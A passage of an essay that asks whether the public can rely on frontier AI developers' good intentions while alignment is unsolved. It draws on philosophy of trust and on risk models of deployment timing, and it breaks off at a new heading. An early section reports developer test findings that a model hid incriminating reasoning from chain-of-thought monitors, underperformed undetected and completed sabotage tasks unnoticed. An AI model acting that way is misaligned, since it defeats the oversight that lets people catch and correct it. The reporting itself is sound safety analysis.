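# Relying on AI developers' good intentions when alignment is unsolved

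## What does it mean to rely on developers' good intentions?

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Developers train a modern system, a large neural network, on text and other data rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They reward it for answers and actions they judge good, then test it. A system that behaves well in a test may be pursuing the intended goal, or it may be pursuing another goal that happens to produce the same behaviour during the test. Researchers call alignment unsolved because nobody knows how to ensure it in highly capable systems.

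The problem is most pressing for frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic whose AI systems are among the most capable yet built. If such a company cannot show that its system will do what the company intends, the public needs something else to rely on. One candidate is the company's good intentions, meaning its sincere wish to avoid harming others. People who rely on those intentions expect the company to show restraint, take precautions and tell the truth even where no law requires it.

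Most people would prefer safety assurance, meaning evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system's risk is acceptably low. A developer can offer assurance about its own product. Verification is stricter because someone checks the developer's claims against evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. People rely on the developer for any claim that has not been verified.

### What two developers reported in September 2026

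OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for more severe misaligned behaviour.

The same overview also reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that models of this type write out, and less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI runs monitors that read this reasoning for signs of trouble. When its testers pushed Astra to evade them, the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI added that these results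 came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it had seen no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text. Those qualifications are fair, but a falling number of flags is reassuring only if the monitors are still as able to detect misbehavior as they used to be. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of auditing alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

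Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A system card is a developer's published account of a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic had recently raised its estimate of the risk. Early in 2026, it described the risk of sabotage by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, as "very low but not negligible". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, it raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

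Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases the rating on estimates of likelihood. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, undetected misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. If they do, it considers the resulting catastrophe only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also acknowledges that it could be wrong, because the models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

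In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on its automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, but conceded that its alignment testing "still has limits". METR (2026), an outside evaluator, also examined the model before release, but it looked at whether the model might speed up AI research and stated that it had not tried to assess alignment. METR drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR signed off on the final text. METR's work is useful, but it does not verify the "low" rating.

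Neither company claimed to have solved alignment. Both offered estimates, with reasons, about systems that they were releasing anyway.

### How good intentions can help

Good intentions do not make an unaligned system safe. If a conscientious company and a callous one run the same training process on the same data, they will get much the same system, with the same hidden faults. The conscientious company's advantage lies only in what it chooses to do about the system. It can decline to build or release it, pay for precautions it could have skipped, and disclose dangers it could have concealed.

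The September releases offer examples of all of these. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Only people and organisations Anthropic has vetted get direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than Fable 5.1. OpenAI monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers have Astra use tools, "with significant compute cost" to itself. It also published the finding that Astra was harder to monitor, which a company interested only in sales would have had some reason to withhold.

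Outsiders should be careful about inferring a developer's motives from its safety precautions. A company may pay for monitoring because it cares about strangers, because it fears lawsuits, or because its largest customers insist. The motive matters for predicting what the company will do when monitoring costs more or fewer people are watching, even though it makes no difference to anyone's safety while the monitoring is in place.

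Each kind of choice also has a limit that good intentions cannot remove. A developer that withholds a model from the public may still use it internally, and Anthropic judges catastrophic harm to be less likely from outside use than from use inside the company. So not releasing a model protects people much less than not building it. Precautions can fail, and OpenAI's monitoring is the same kind of safeguard that Astra could sometimes evade in tests. Disclosure helps only if someone who hears the warning can act on it.

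A developer's choices also affect what other developers do, even if its own intentions are excellent. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use in Astra of "looped Transformers", a design in which the model passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. They feared that this would set a precedent and that other companies would extend the technique until humans could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

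Relying on a developer's good intentions works only if the developer is also competent and free to act. A company that does not see a danger cannot guard against it, disclose it or hold back because of it, however good its intentions. A chief executive may see the danger and want to delay a release, but answer to investors who will replace anyone who delays, or face a rival who will ship the same product next month. Philosophers who write about trust between individuals usually discuss competence and willingness. They can often assume that a willing person is able to act, but that assumption is unsafe for a company.

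### Trust and mere reliance

People rely on many things that they do not trust. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who relies on the weather not to turn suddenly cold and on a chair to hold her. Many philosophers would deny that she trusts the weather or the chair.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from other kinds of reliance. To trust people is to rely on their good will towards oneself, rather than on their habits, fears or other motives. This is why a failure of trust can feel like a betrayal. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying only on his habits. Baier first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's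 possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. A person who depends on someone's good will is therefore exposed to its limits.

Baier's shopkeeper is in much the same position as a company that sells AI. His customers can rely on his concern for profits to make him guard his shelves against poisoners. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while he can satisfy that want "without frustrating his wish to increase his profits". Usually he would do the same things for profit as out of good will, so his customers cannot tell which motive is protecting their food until the two conflict.

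Baier also describes trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and leaves B some discretion in looking after it. People can therefore betray a trust while meaning well. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way "however great his good will", because he took charge of something the parents had not entrusted to him. A developer that sets out to remake medicine or the economy for everyone's benefit may be in a similar position. Even if the developer sincerely wants to help, the public may still ask who entrusted it with that task.

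The political scientist Russell Hardin bases trust on self-interest. A passage from his book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), collected by the research project InterPARES Trust, describes trust as "encapsulated interest", meaning that we trust people who value their continuing relationship with us and therefore have their own reasons to take our interests seriously. This account suits companies well because it doesn't require us to decide whether a company can feel kindness. It also helps identify the people a developer has least reason to protect. A developer wants to keep its customers, staff and investors, but it has no such relationship with a farmer abroad who will never buy its product, or with people not yet born.

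The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out an objection to Hardin about an employer who treats the women on his staff decently only because he wants them near him for his sexual daydreams. He serves enough of their interests to keep them, but ignores one they would care about very much if they knew about the daydreams. By Hardin's definition he is trustworthy, but the women would rightly disagree. A company that conceals a risk from its customers is similar, since the relationship lasts as long as they don't find out.

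Another complaint, which *Trust, Distrust, and Power* by Farrell attributes to the philosopher Lawrence Becker, is that trust in Hardin's sense cannot ultimately be distinguished from knowledge and power. Farrell thinks Becker over-simplifies, but the complaint still points to a weakness in the public's position. Most people know little about what happens inside a frontier developer and have little power to make it value a relationship with them.

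In *A Point of View* in 2012, the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who had given the BBC's 2002 Reith lectures on trust, questioned whether people who ask "How can we restore trust?" are missing the point. Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person being trusted, and either can exist without the other. O'Neill wants people to trust those who deserve it and refuse trust to those who do not, so a campaign that merely made the public feel better about AI companies would not be an achievement. The public can err by believing a careless developer or by dismissing a careful one that is reporting a real danger.

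Surveys are a poor guide to which AI developers deserve trust. In a note to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), O'Neill accepts that consumer rankings can help people decide what to trust, but only when a representative sample of people has rated standardised products. A poll on which AI company people trust most does not meet that condition, so it mainly shows how the public feels and provides very little evidence about the companies.

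O'Neill also rejects Baier's view that trust requires good will, and people do seem to trust strangers without presuming any. If she is right, the public could reasonably trust a developer for its competence and honesty without settling how much its directors care.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who monitors and constrains someone else beyond a certain point is trusting that person less. On this view, every effective outside check, such as an audit or a safety case (a structured, reviewable argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use), reduces how much the public has to take on trust. An honest developer may find that insulting, and there is a respectable argument for leaving some room for trust. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting the worst, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers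 call this therapeutic trust. It might work on companies too, but misplaced trust in an AI developer could do far more harm than the loss of a car.

### How sure would the public have to be?

Some theorists set motives aside and treat trust as a bet. The sociologist James Coleman gave this approach its best-known rule. Let *p* be the probability that the trusted party proves trustworthy, *G* the truster's gain if so, and *L* the truster's loss if not. Refusing to trust leaves things as they were. Trusting then pays on average when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

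*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*

Adding *pL* to both sides gives *p*(*G* + *L*) > *L*, and therefore:

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

When the gain and the loss are equal, *p* must exceed 0.5. When the loss is nine times the gain, *p* must exceed 0.9. When it is 99 times the gain, the threshold is 99/(1 + 99), or 0.99, so the chance of failure must be below one in a hundred.

The threshold is harder to reach than it looks, because the developer needs several qualities at once. Suppose that trustworthy conduct requires good intentions, competence and freedom to act, and that these are independent. If the public is 99 per cent sure of each, the probability of all three is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.97, which is below the threshold. To reach it, the public would have to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each.

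Unsolved alignment makes the condition harder to meet. Let *q* be the probability that a system turns out safe when a trustworthy developer goes ahead with it, and assume for simplicity that an untrustworthy developer always brings about the loss. The condition is now *pq* > 0.99. If *q* is 0.98, no value of *p* is high enough. Even if the developer is certain to be trustworthy (*p* = 1), *pq* is only 0.98. Such a developer would still help, because it would not go ahead if it knew that *q* was 0.98. Good intentions therefore protect people by leading a developer to stop, but they add nothing to the safety of a system that the developer has wrongly decided to run.

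In practice nobody knows these probabilities to two decimal places. Hardin pointed out in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* (1992) that theories basing trust on objective risks and benefits overlook this difficulty, since people have to choose based on what they happen to know. A shopper who has bought from the same grocer for twenty years has a record to go on, but the public has no comparable record of how frontier developers behave when a catastrophe is a real prospect. The word "low" in a system card does not show whether a system falls above or below 0.99.

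Coleman's rule also has no term for a loss that cannot be undone. It compares averages, which make sense for bets that people can repeat. Someone cheated by a tradesman can go elsewhere next time, and a run of good bargains will make up for the bad one. If an AI system kills a great many people or escapes human control for good, there may be no later chance to recover or apply the lesson. Making *L* enormous to account for this would push the required *p* so close to 1 that no evidence about a company's character could support it. If *L* is infinite, the rule forbids any act that carries any chance of catastrophe, and people who followed it could do very little. There may be a sensible policy between these extremes, but the formula does not help to find it.

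The other omission is consent. Coleman's truster decides whether to take the bet, and both the gain and the loss are hers. Most of the people whom an unaligned system could harm never get to make that decision. Much of the gain may go to the developer while the loss falls on them, which is why it matters who stands to gain from a risk. Baier suggests that in proper trust the trusted party should have had some opportunity to accept or reject the role. With frontier AI, the people doing the trusting are the ones who have had no such opportunity. It is more accurate to say that they are exposed to the developer than that they trust it.

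### Three claims about good intentions

Someone who speaks up for developers' good intentions may be making any of these claims:

1. Good intentions are better than bad ones.
2. Good intentions are the best protection left while alignment is unsolved.
3. Good intentions justify letting a developer proceed.

They are easy to run together, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

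Hardly anyone disputes that good intentions are better than bad ones. A developer that wants to avoid harm is more likely to stop, pay for safeguards and warn others. The main reservation is that a reputation for good intentions can also do damage, if legislators and customers become less vigilant because the people in charge seem decent.

Judging whether good intentions are the best protection left requires comparing them with at least three alternatives. Developers or governments could halt work on more capable systems until someone finds a way to align them. Public authorities could decide, through law or licensing, which systems a company may build and on what terms. Or developers could go ahead only with verified safety, meaning that people outside the company have checked the evidence and found the risk acceptably low.

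All three alternatives have drawbacks, and all still require trust. A stop delays any good the systems would have done, and each party needs a way to know that the others have stopped too. Public control means relying on officials instead, which raises the same questions about their intentions, competence and freedom to act. Verified safety depends on evaluators having enough access and on tests measuring the right thing. For its evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran five tasks, which falls far short of establishing whether the model is safe. A defender of good intentions can fairly say that these alternatives are still partly hypothetical, while developers are already making choices.

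That reply does not support the claim that good intentions justify letting a developer proceed, because the best of several weak protections may still be too weak. A defender of this stronger claim has to show that the risk is acceptable given the size of the loss, and that the developer is entitled to impose it on people who have not agreed to it. Sincerity matters to the first point only insofar as it affects the developer's choices, and it is irrelevant to the second.

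A well-meaning developer can also support alternatives to relying on its good intentions. It can ask for laws that would bind it, back a stop that its rivals also observe, or let outsiders test its models before release, as Anthropic did with METR.

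## Why would it help if developers refused risks from which only they gain?

A frontier developer could cause a catastrophe by mistake, or it could see the danger clearly and go ahead because most of the harm would fall on other people. Good intentions offer little protection against mistakes, but they should stop a developer from knowingly risking strangers' lives for its own benefit. If the public could count on every developer to refuse such risks, it would have less to worry about, though how much less depends on how many of the dangerous steps in AI development are of this kind.

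### The argument in steps

This argument is a reconstruction. Several writers have come close to it, but none has made it in this form. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a system that might cause a catastrophe, and let *p* now stand for the probability that it does. *G*₁ is the developer's average gain from the release, allowing for the chance that the gain never arrives, and *L*₁ is its loss in the catastrophe. *G*₂ and *L*₂ are the average gain and the loss for everyone else.

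1. A developer that thinks only of itself wants to release the system if *G*₁ > *pL*₁.
2. Other people benefit on average only if *G*₂ > *pL*₂.
3. The developer may collect much of the gain while other people bear nearly all of the loss, so the developer's condition can hold when theirs fails.

| | Others expect to gain (*G*₂ > *pL*₂) | Others expect to lose (*G*₂ < *pL*₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer expects to gain (*G*₁ > *pL*₁) | Shared gain: the developer wants to act, and others benefit | **Sole-gain action: the developer wants to act, and others pay for it** |
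| Developer expects to lose (*G*₁ < *pL*₁) | Sacrifice: others would benefit, but the developer has no selfish reason to act | Nobody has a reason to act |

Even a selfish developer avoids risks that it believes are bad for itself. If it also reliably refused risks from which only it would gain, it would take only risks that it believed were good for other people too.

Equivalently, the developer wants to act whenever *p* is below *G*₁/*L*₁, and others benefit whenever *p* is below *G*₂/*L*₂. Suppose the developer would lose 20 times as much in a catastrophe as it stands to gain, and others would lose 1,000 times as much as they stand to gain. The developer will accept any risk below 5 per cent, but others lose from any risk above 0.1 per cent. Any action with a risk between these limits is a sole-gain action. A developer with good intentions would accept only risks below 0.1 per cent.

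The argument is appealing partly because developers would have to give up so little. They could still make money, and nobody would ask them to accept a loss for the sake of others. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes a similar point about whole companies. Its authors believe many companies would prefer a level of risk close to what is best for society. If so, the companies still face a collective action problem, because each needs to know that the others will hold back too.

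But a developer can easily move a risk out of the sole-gain cell. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders draws on three years of alignment work at OpenAI to describe how a developer in a race reasons. The developer considers a step that would be bad for other people, then justifies it because it improves the developer's chance of beating a rival whose victory would be worse for the world. Once the developer counts its own victory as a benefit to everyone, *G*₂ goes up and the step becomes a shared gain, even though the system is just as dangerous as before. A sincere developer that thinks badly enough of its rivals can therefore obey the rule and still take very large risks.

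### Why people who dislike extinction may still risk it

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, explains why a rule against risking human extinction is needed even though almost everyone opposes extinction. Most of the harm from extinction would fall on people other than the one who takes the risk, so a person acting for private gain will take more risk than is best for society, even if she cares about humanity.

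In one of Grace's examples, a customer must choose between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. She believes that spending money on such AI systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and she doesn't want that to happen. But her own purchase would contribute very little to the problem, and it would save her $9,900.

In another example, someone must either deploy the largest AI model yet or try to call off the project. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model threatens humanity, and she values humanity's future at most ten times as much as her career. Her expected loss from deploying is therefore at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 of a career. If stopping would end her career, she goes ahead. She would stop only if the risk rose above 10 per cent, or if she valued humanity's future at more than 100 careers.

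For everyone else, the calculation is very different. With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Yet the person in the example is neither lying nor callous when she says she cares about humanity. The argument works only if a developer both dislikes extinction and gives other people's losses about as much weight as those people do.

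Public statements of concern do not show that a developer refuses such risks. The mathematician Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed an open letter in May 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI. The person in Grace's example could have signed it in good faith.

Grace expects such situations to be common. In many scenarios the disaster comes decades after the decisions that led to it, and people tend to care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. A badly aligned system may also be very useful at first. A mining company might profit for years from an AI system that pursued coal aggressively, and the harm would come only once the system had the resources to mine on a destructive scale.

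A risk feels even smaller to someone who expects others to take it anyway. Suppose the person in the example thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody else will run the same risk if she stops. Stopping then removes only a tenth of the danger, so her expected loss from going ahead falls from a tenth of a career to a hundredth. Grace observes that this can give people a reason to deploy a dangerous system they would never deploy if the decision were theirs alone.

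The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* argues that judging each system only by the danger it adds to what already exists leads to catastrophe in "baby steps". A commenter replied that people who build advanced AI aren't relying on marginal risk as an excuse, because they believe their own contribution improves the odds of a good future. That may well describe their motives accurately, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because several developers can each believe this and together create a danger that none would have created alone.

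### Developers would die too

An obvious objection is that a system that killed everybody would also kill the developer's directors and staff, and their children. In that case *L*₁ would be far larger than the loss of a career.

The objection is partly right. Suppose the person in Grace's example values her own life and her family's at 100 careers, in addition to the ten careers at which she values humanity's future. At a 1 per cent risk, her expected loss is now 1.1 careers, and she calls off the project. At 0.5 per cent it is 0.55 of a career, and she goes ahead, even though the expected number of deaths is 40 million. Fear for her own life has made her more careful, but she still gives far too little weight to everyone else's.

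If a disaster killed everyone, the developer's directors would each lose about as much as any other person, but they stand to gain more from taking the risk. A chief executive who could become immensely rich and famous has more reason to risk death than a shop assistant who would get somewhat better software. If the executive's gain is ten times as large, self-interest will lead her to accept ten times the risk. The objection also fails for disasters that would spare the developer, such as one that kills a million people in another country or one that happens after the directors have died of old age.

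Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, gives a further reason why wanting to survive is not enough. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system able to do roughly anything a human can. The model supposes that humanity faces some yearly risk of extinction from other causes, *b*, and that a successful superintelligent system would remove it. Meanwhile, safety work reduces the danger of deploying the system at a yearly rate *r*. Waiting makes the system safer but leaves humanity exposed to everything else for longer. The best moment to deploy comes when those effects balance, which happens when the danger of deployment has fallen to

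*b* / (*b* + *r*)

If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and safety work cuts the danger by 10 per cent a year, humanity should wait to deploy until the danger is down to about 1 per cent. But Binder notes that most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, which is less secure than the survival of the species. A government that feared nuclear war might put its own background risk at 1 per cent a year. By the same formula, it should deploy when the danger is down to about 9 per cent.

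Safety research can therefore make things worse. Suppose researchers publish a technique that cuts the danger of deployment from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. The frightened government would have waited at 15 per cent but now deploys, even though humanity as a whole would still do better to wait. The government very much wants to survive, but it expects to gain from deploying, while everyone else expects to lose.

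### Gambles in which everyone gains on average

Developers may take risks from which only they gain without meaning any harm. But even if they never did, a rule against taking such risks would allow enormous risks as long as the possible benefits to others were enormous too.

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how far this can go. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. To him it is more like risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people already die every day and a superintelligent system might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful system would give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the system kills everyone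 at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. At a risk of 90 per cent, people would expect 140 more years on average instead of 40. A developer that launched on those terms would be risking everyone's life on a nine-in-ten chance of disaster, and by the table above it would be providing a shared gain.

Bostrom observes that most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. One way to allow for this is to count later years of life as worth less than earlier ones. With the adjustment he uses, the limit in the simple model falls only from 97 to about 93 per cent.

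The comparison with never launching does much more to drive the result. Once waiting is an option, and waiting makes the system safer, a launch is worthwhile only when a further delay would cost more than it saves. Bostrom's formula puts the acceptable risk at that moment at

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate of 1 in 40, *m*₁ is the rate of 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch, and *r* is again the pace of safety progress. If safety work cuts the danger by 10 per cent a year, the acceptable risk is about 19 per cent. That is far below 97 per cent, but far above the 1 per cent that Binder's model gives for the same rate of progress. Binder considers what is best for humanity's long-term survival, while Bostrom considers what is best for the people alive today. A developer who asks whether "others" gain has to choose which people to count, and the choice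 can change the acceptable risk about twentyfold.

The acceptable risk differs even among people alive today. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should favour launching once the risk is below about 48 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is below about 13 per cent. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. A launch at 19 per cent risk would be good for people on average but bad for most of the young.

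These numbers are close to developers' own estimates. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the existential risk from AI at between 10 and 25 per cent in 2023. Someone who accepted both that estimate and Bostrom's assumptions could sincerely conclude that an immediate launch would benefit the world.

Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he does not recommend a launch at any particular risk. He also leaves out who gets the "disproportionate profits and glory" from a successful launch. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply evidently written by Bostrom adds that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds these disclaimers too convenient. He thinks that readers with power will take the calculation as advice, and that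 hardly anyone would accept a large risk of death in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000.

The problem gets worse when developers take risks repeatedly. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the largest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent for AI development as a whole. If developers instead accepted a 2 per cent risk for each new model, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which drops below one half at the 35th release. Each release, considered separately, might still pass the test of benefiting others.

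All these calculations also depend on the developer's own estimate of *p*, which is as uncertain as the probabilities in Coleman's rule. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that, for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. A developer that refuses every action it recognises as benefiting only itself will still take those it wrongly believes benefit others too.

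### Saunders's stricter rule

Saunders proposes that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". A developer would have to make a written case that covers the harms to the rest of society and examines the benefits as rigorously as the risks. Independent people would then review it for bias. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but benefits ten times as large might be, if the developer was confident that its calculations were not wrong by a factor of ten.

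In the notation used earlier, a tenfold margin means *G*₂ > 10*pL*₂, which divides the acceptable risk by ten when the gain is fixed. That is a sensible allowance for error and wishful thinking, but it does little to limit risk when the promised benefit is very large. In Bostrom's simple model, success adds 1,360 years to the average life and failure takes away 40, so requiring the expected gain to be ten times the expected loss still permits any risk up to about 77 per cent.

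Saunders would clearly not accept that. He suspects that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would have been too high for the first nuclear test. His rule therefore depends less on the ratio than on the evidence. No developer has anything close to overwhelming evidence that its system would let people live for 1,400 years, and a reviewer who was as rigorous about benefits as about risks would not let the developer count that figure.

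Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might offer. Mathematical proof would be best, but he considers it unattainable for AI. Next he ranks a well-tested theory of the technology, a safety case that scientists broadly accept, and extensive tests that try and fail to make the system do something dangerous. Fixing one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause ranks much lower, because nobody can tell how many similar faults remain. A general feeling that the system is probably fine ranks last. Saunders would prefer a safety case showing that the risk is acceptably low whatever the benefits. He fears that nobody will understand AI well enough to write one, so he falls back on weighing risks against benefits.

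People can disagree even when the evidence is strong. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life. Saunders thinks their calculations ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt. Häggström is less satisfied, since the physicists ended their report, published in 1946, by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". If people still disagree about a question of nuclear physics, independent reviewers will probably disagree about AI, where the theory is much weaker. Under a rule that requires overwhelming evidence, the developer should then have to wait.

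Saunders came to these principles through a discussion inside OpenAI. Its draft safety framework described "Critical" systems that could endanger humanity, but did not say whether the company would release one. By his account, a senior executive asked whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy such a system. The executive may have believed that the release would be good for the world, in which case the sole-gain rule would give no protection. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release high-risk systems until OpenAI had reduced the risk, and he credits the company with making one.

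### Whose decision is it?

Häggström describes a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to open and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release a new model. He concedes that a new model might do far more good than saving five minutes. But far more lives are at stake, nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, and the people at risk haven't been asked, as the passengers were.

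The sole-gain rule would let a driver speed up without asking his passengers, if he had correctly worked out that they would gain on average. A surgeon who operated without telling the patient would be committing an assault, even if the operation was a good bet. Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out consent, and Häggström criticises him for this.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and then looks for ethically troubling combinations of these roles. A frontier developer decides and benefits, and in the worst case it is exposed as well. Most other people are exposed, and also benefit if the developer is right, but have no part in the decision. A developer that refuses risks from which only it gains ensures only that it believes the people it exposes will also benefit.

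Requiring everyone's consent is impractical. Häggström cites an earlier paper in which Hansson explained that if each person can veto a project that affects millions, no such project will ever go ahead, and much of the technological progress that has made people richer would have been impossible. But if individuals have no veto, they cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to say they have given informed consent.

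Some ethicists of risk take a position between those extremes. They presume that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may override it only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Road traffic arguably qualifies, since drivers endanger one another, nearly everyone benefits from being able to travel, and the same laws apply to all. Frontier AI is harder to justify this way, because a few companies create the risk, and most of the people exposed to it cannot impose a comparable risk on those companies or share in a comparable benefit.

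Häggström wants collective consent instead. His 2025 paper calls for elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand, and *Full speed ahead!* suggests that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. No existing institution could hold such a vote. Saunders's version is easier to act on. He thinks a developer should seek the broadest legitimate authority it can, informing legislators and involving people in other countries where possible. At the very least, he thinks, some of the people deciding should have no money or power at stake. He would not leave the decision to the engineers either, because people who have spent years building something and trying to make it safe find it hard to think critically about how it might go wrong.

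Bostrom's argument suggests a serious objection. People also die from delay if a superintelligent system would have cured them, and nobody has asked the dying whether they consent to wait. This is a good reason to give the old and the sick a say, but it doesn't give a developer the right to decide for them, particularly when a mistake would also kill people who wanted to wait.

### Sharing the gains

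If the trouble with an action is that only the developer gains, one remedy is to make sure that others gain too. *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) discusses the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 guidelines that includes the statement that AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". The psychologist Joshua Greene explained to Conn that the principle's message to whoever first obtains advanced AI is "It's not yours." Bostrom's earlier "common good principle" similarly holds that people should develop superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity.

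The philosopher Patrick Lin was uneasy about the Asilomar principle. He told Conn that it presupposes that ethics is about benefiting as many people as possible, which can justify severely harming a few people if the rest gain enough. The sole-gain rule has the same weakness, because it adds together the gains and losses of everyone except the developer.

Neither principle specifies who would receive what. O'Keefe's talk *The Windfall Clause* (2019) presented a way to put the common good principle into practice, and the report *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) worked out the details. A company would sign the clause voluntarily but would then be legally bound to give away part of its profits if they ever reached an extraordinary level, which the report sets at roughly 1 per cent of the world's total economic output. A small obligation would begin earlier, to show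 that the arrangement worked.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit within that band to be given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

These rates are illustrative and work like income tax bands. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of about $488 billion, or a tenth of its profits. When they wrote, Apple's profits were about 0.06 per cent of world output, so even Apple would have owed nothing.

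Signing would cost a company very little unless it became richer than almost any company in history. O'Keefe and colleagues treat this as an advantage because it helps make the clause compatible with directors' legal duties to their company. They also list selfish reasons to sign, such as attracting staff and discouraging governments from imposing heavy taxes. But they also call signing a "costly signal" of ethical intent, which is hard to reconcile with these points, because a promise that costs little and is good for business is weak evidence that the company would refuse a profitable risk.

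The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* makes a different criticism, that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. By then the signatory would have taken most of the risks that made it rich.

The clause only modestly changes the conditions in the table of gains and losses. If a company has to give away a tenth of its profits, and profit is all it wants, *G*₁ falls by a tenth. A company that would have accepted a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe will now accept 4.5 per cent. For the public, $488 billion divided equally among eight billion people is about $61 each, and they receive it only if the system works. The money therefore does nothing for the victims of a failure, and *L*₂ stays the same.

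Sharing more generously could even increase the risk that the rule permits. As *G*₂ rises, sole-gain actions become shared gains, and a developer that had been holding back for other people's sake would feel free to take them. That may be an improvement if those people would have accepted the bargain, but the developer would have accepted it for them. O'Keefe and colleagues want the body that distributes the money to have political legitimacy, but the company that signs the clause would still decide for itself whether to build the system that earns the money.

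## What if a well-meaning developer misjudges the danger?

Even a sincere developer makes mistakes, and when several developers can take the same dangerous step, the public is exposed to the mistakes of all of them. Only one has to go ahead, and it will usually be the one that is most optimistic about the risk.

### The most optimistic estimate decides

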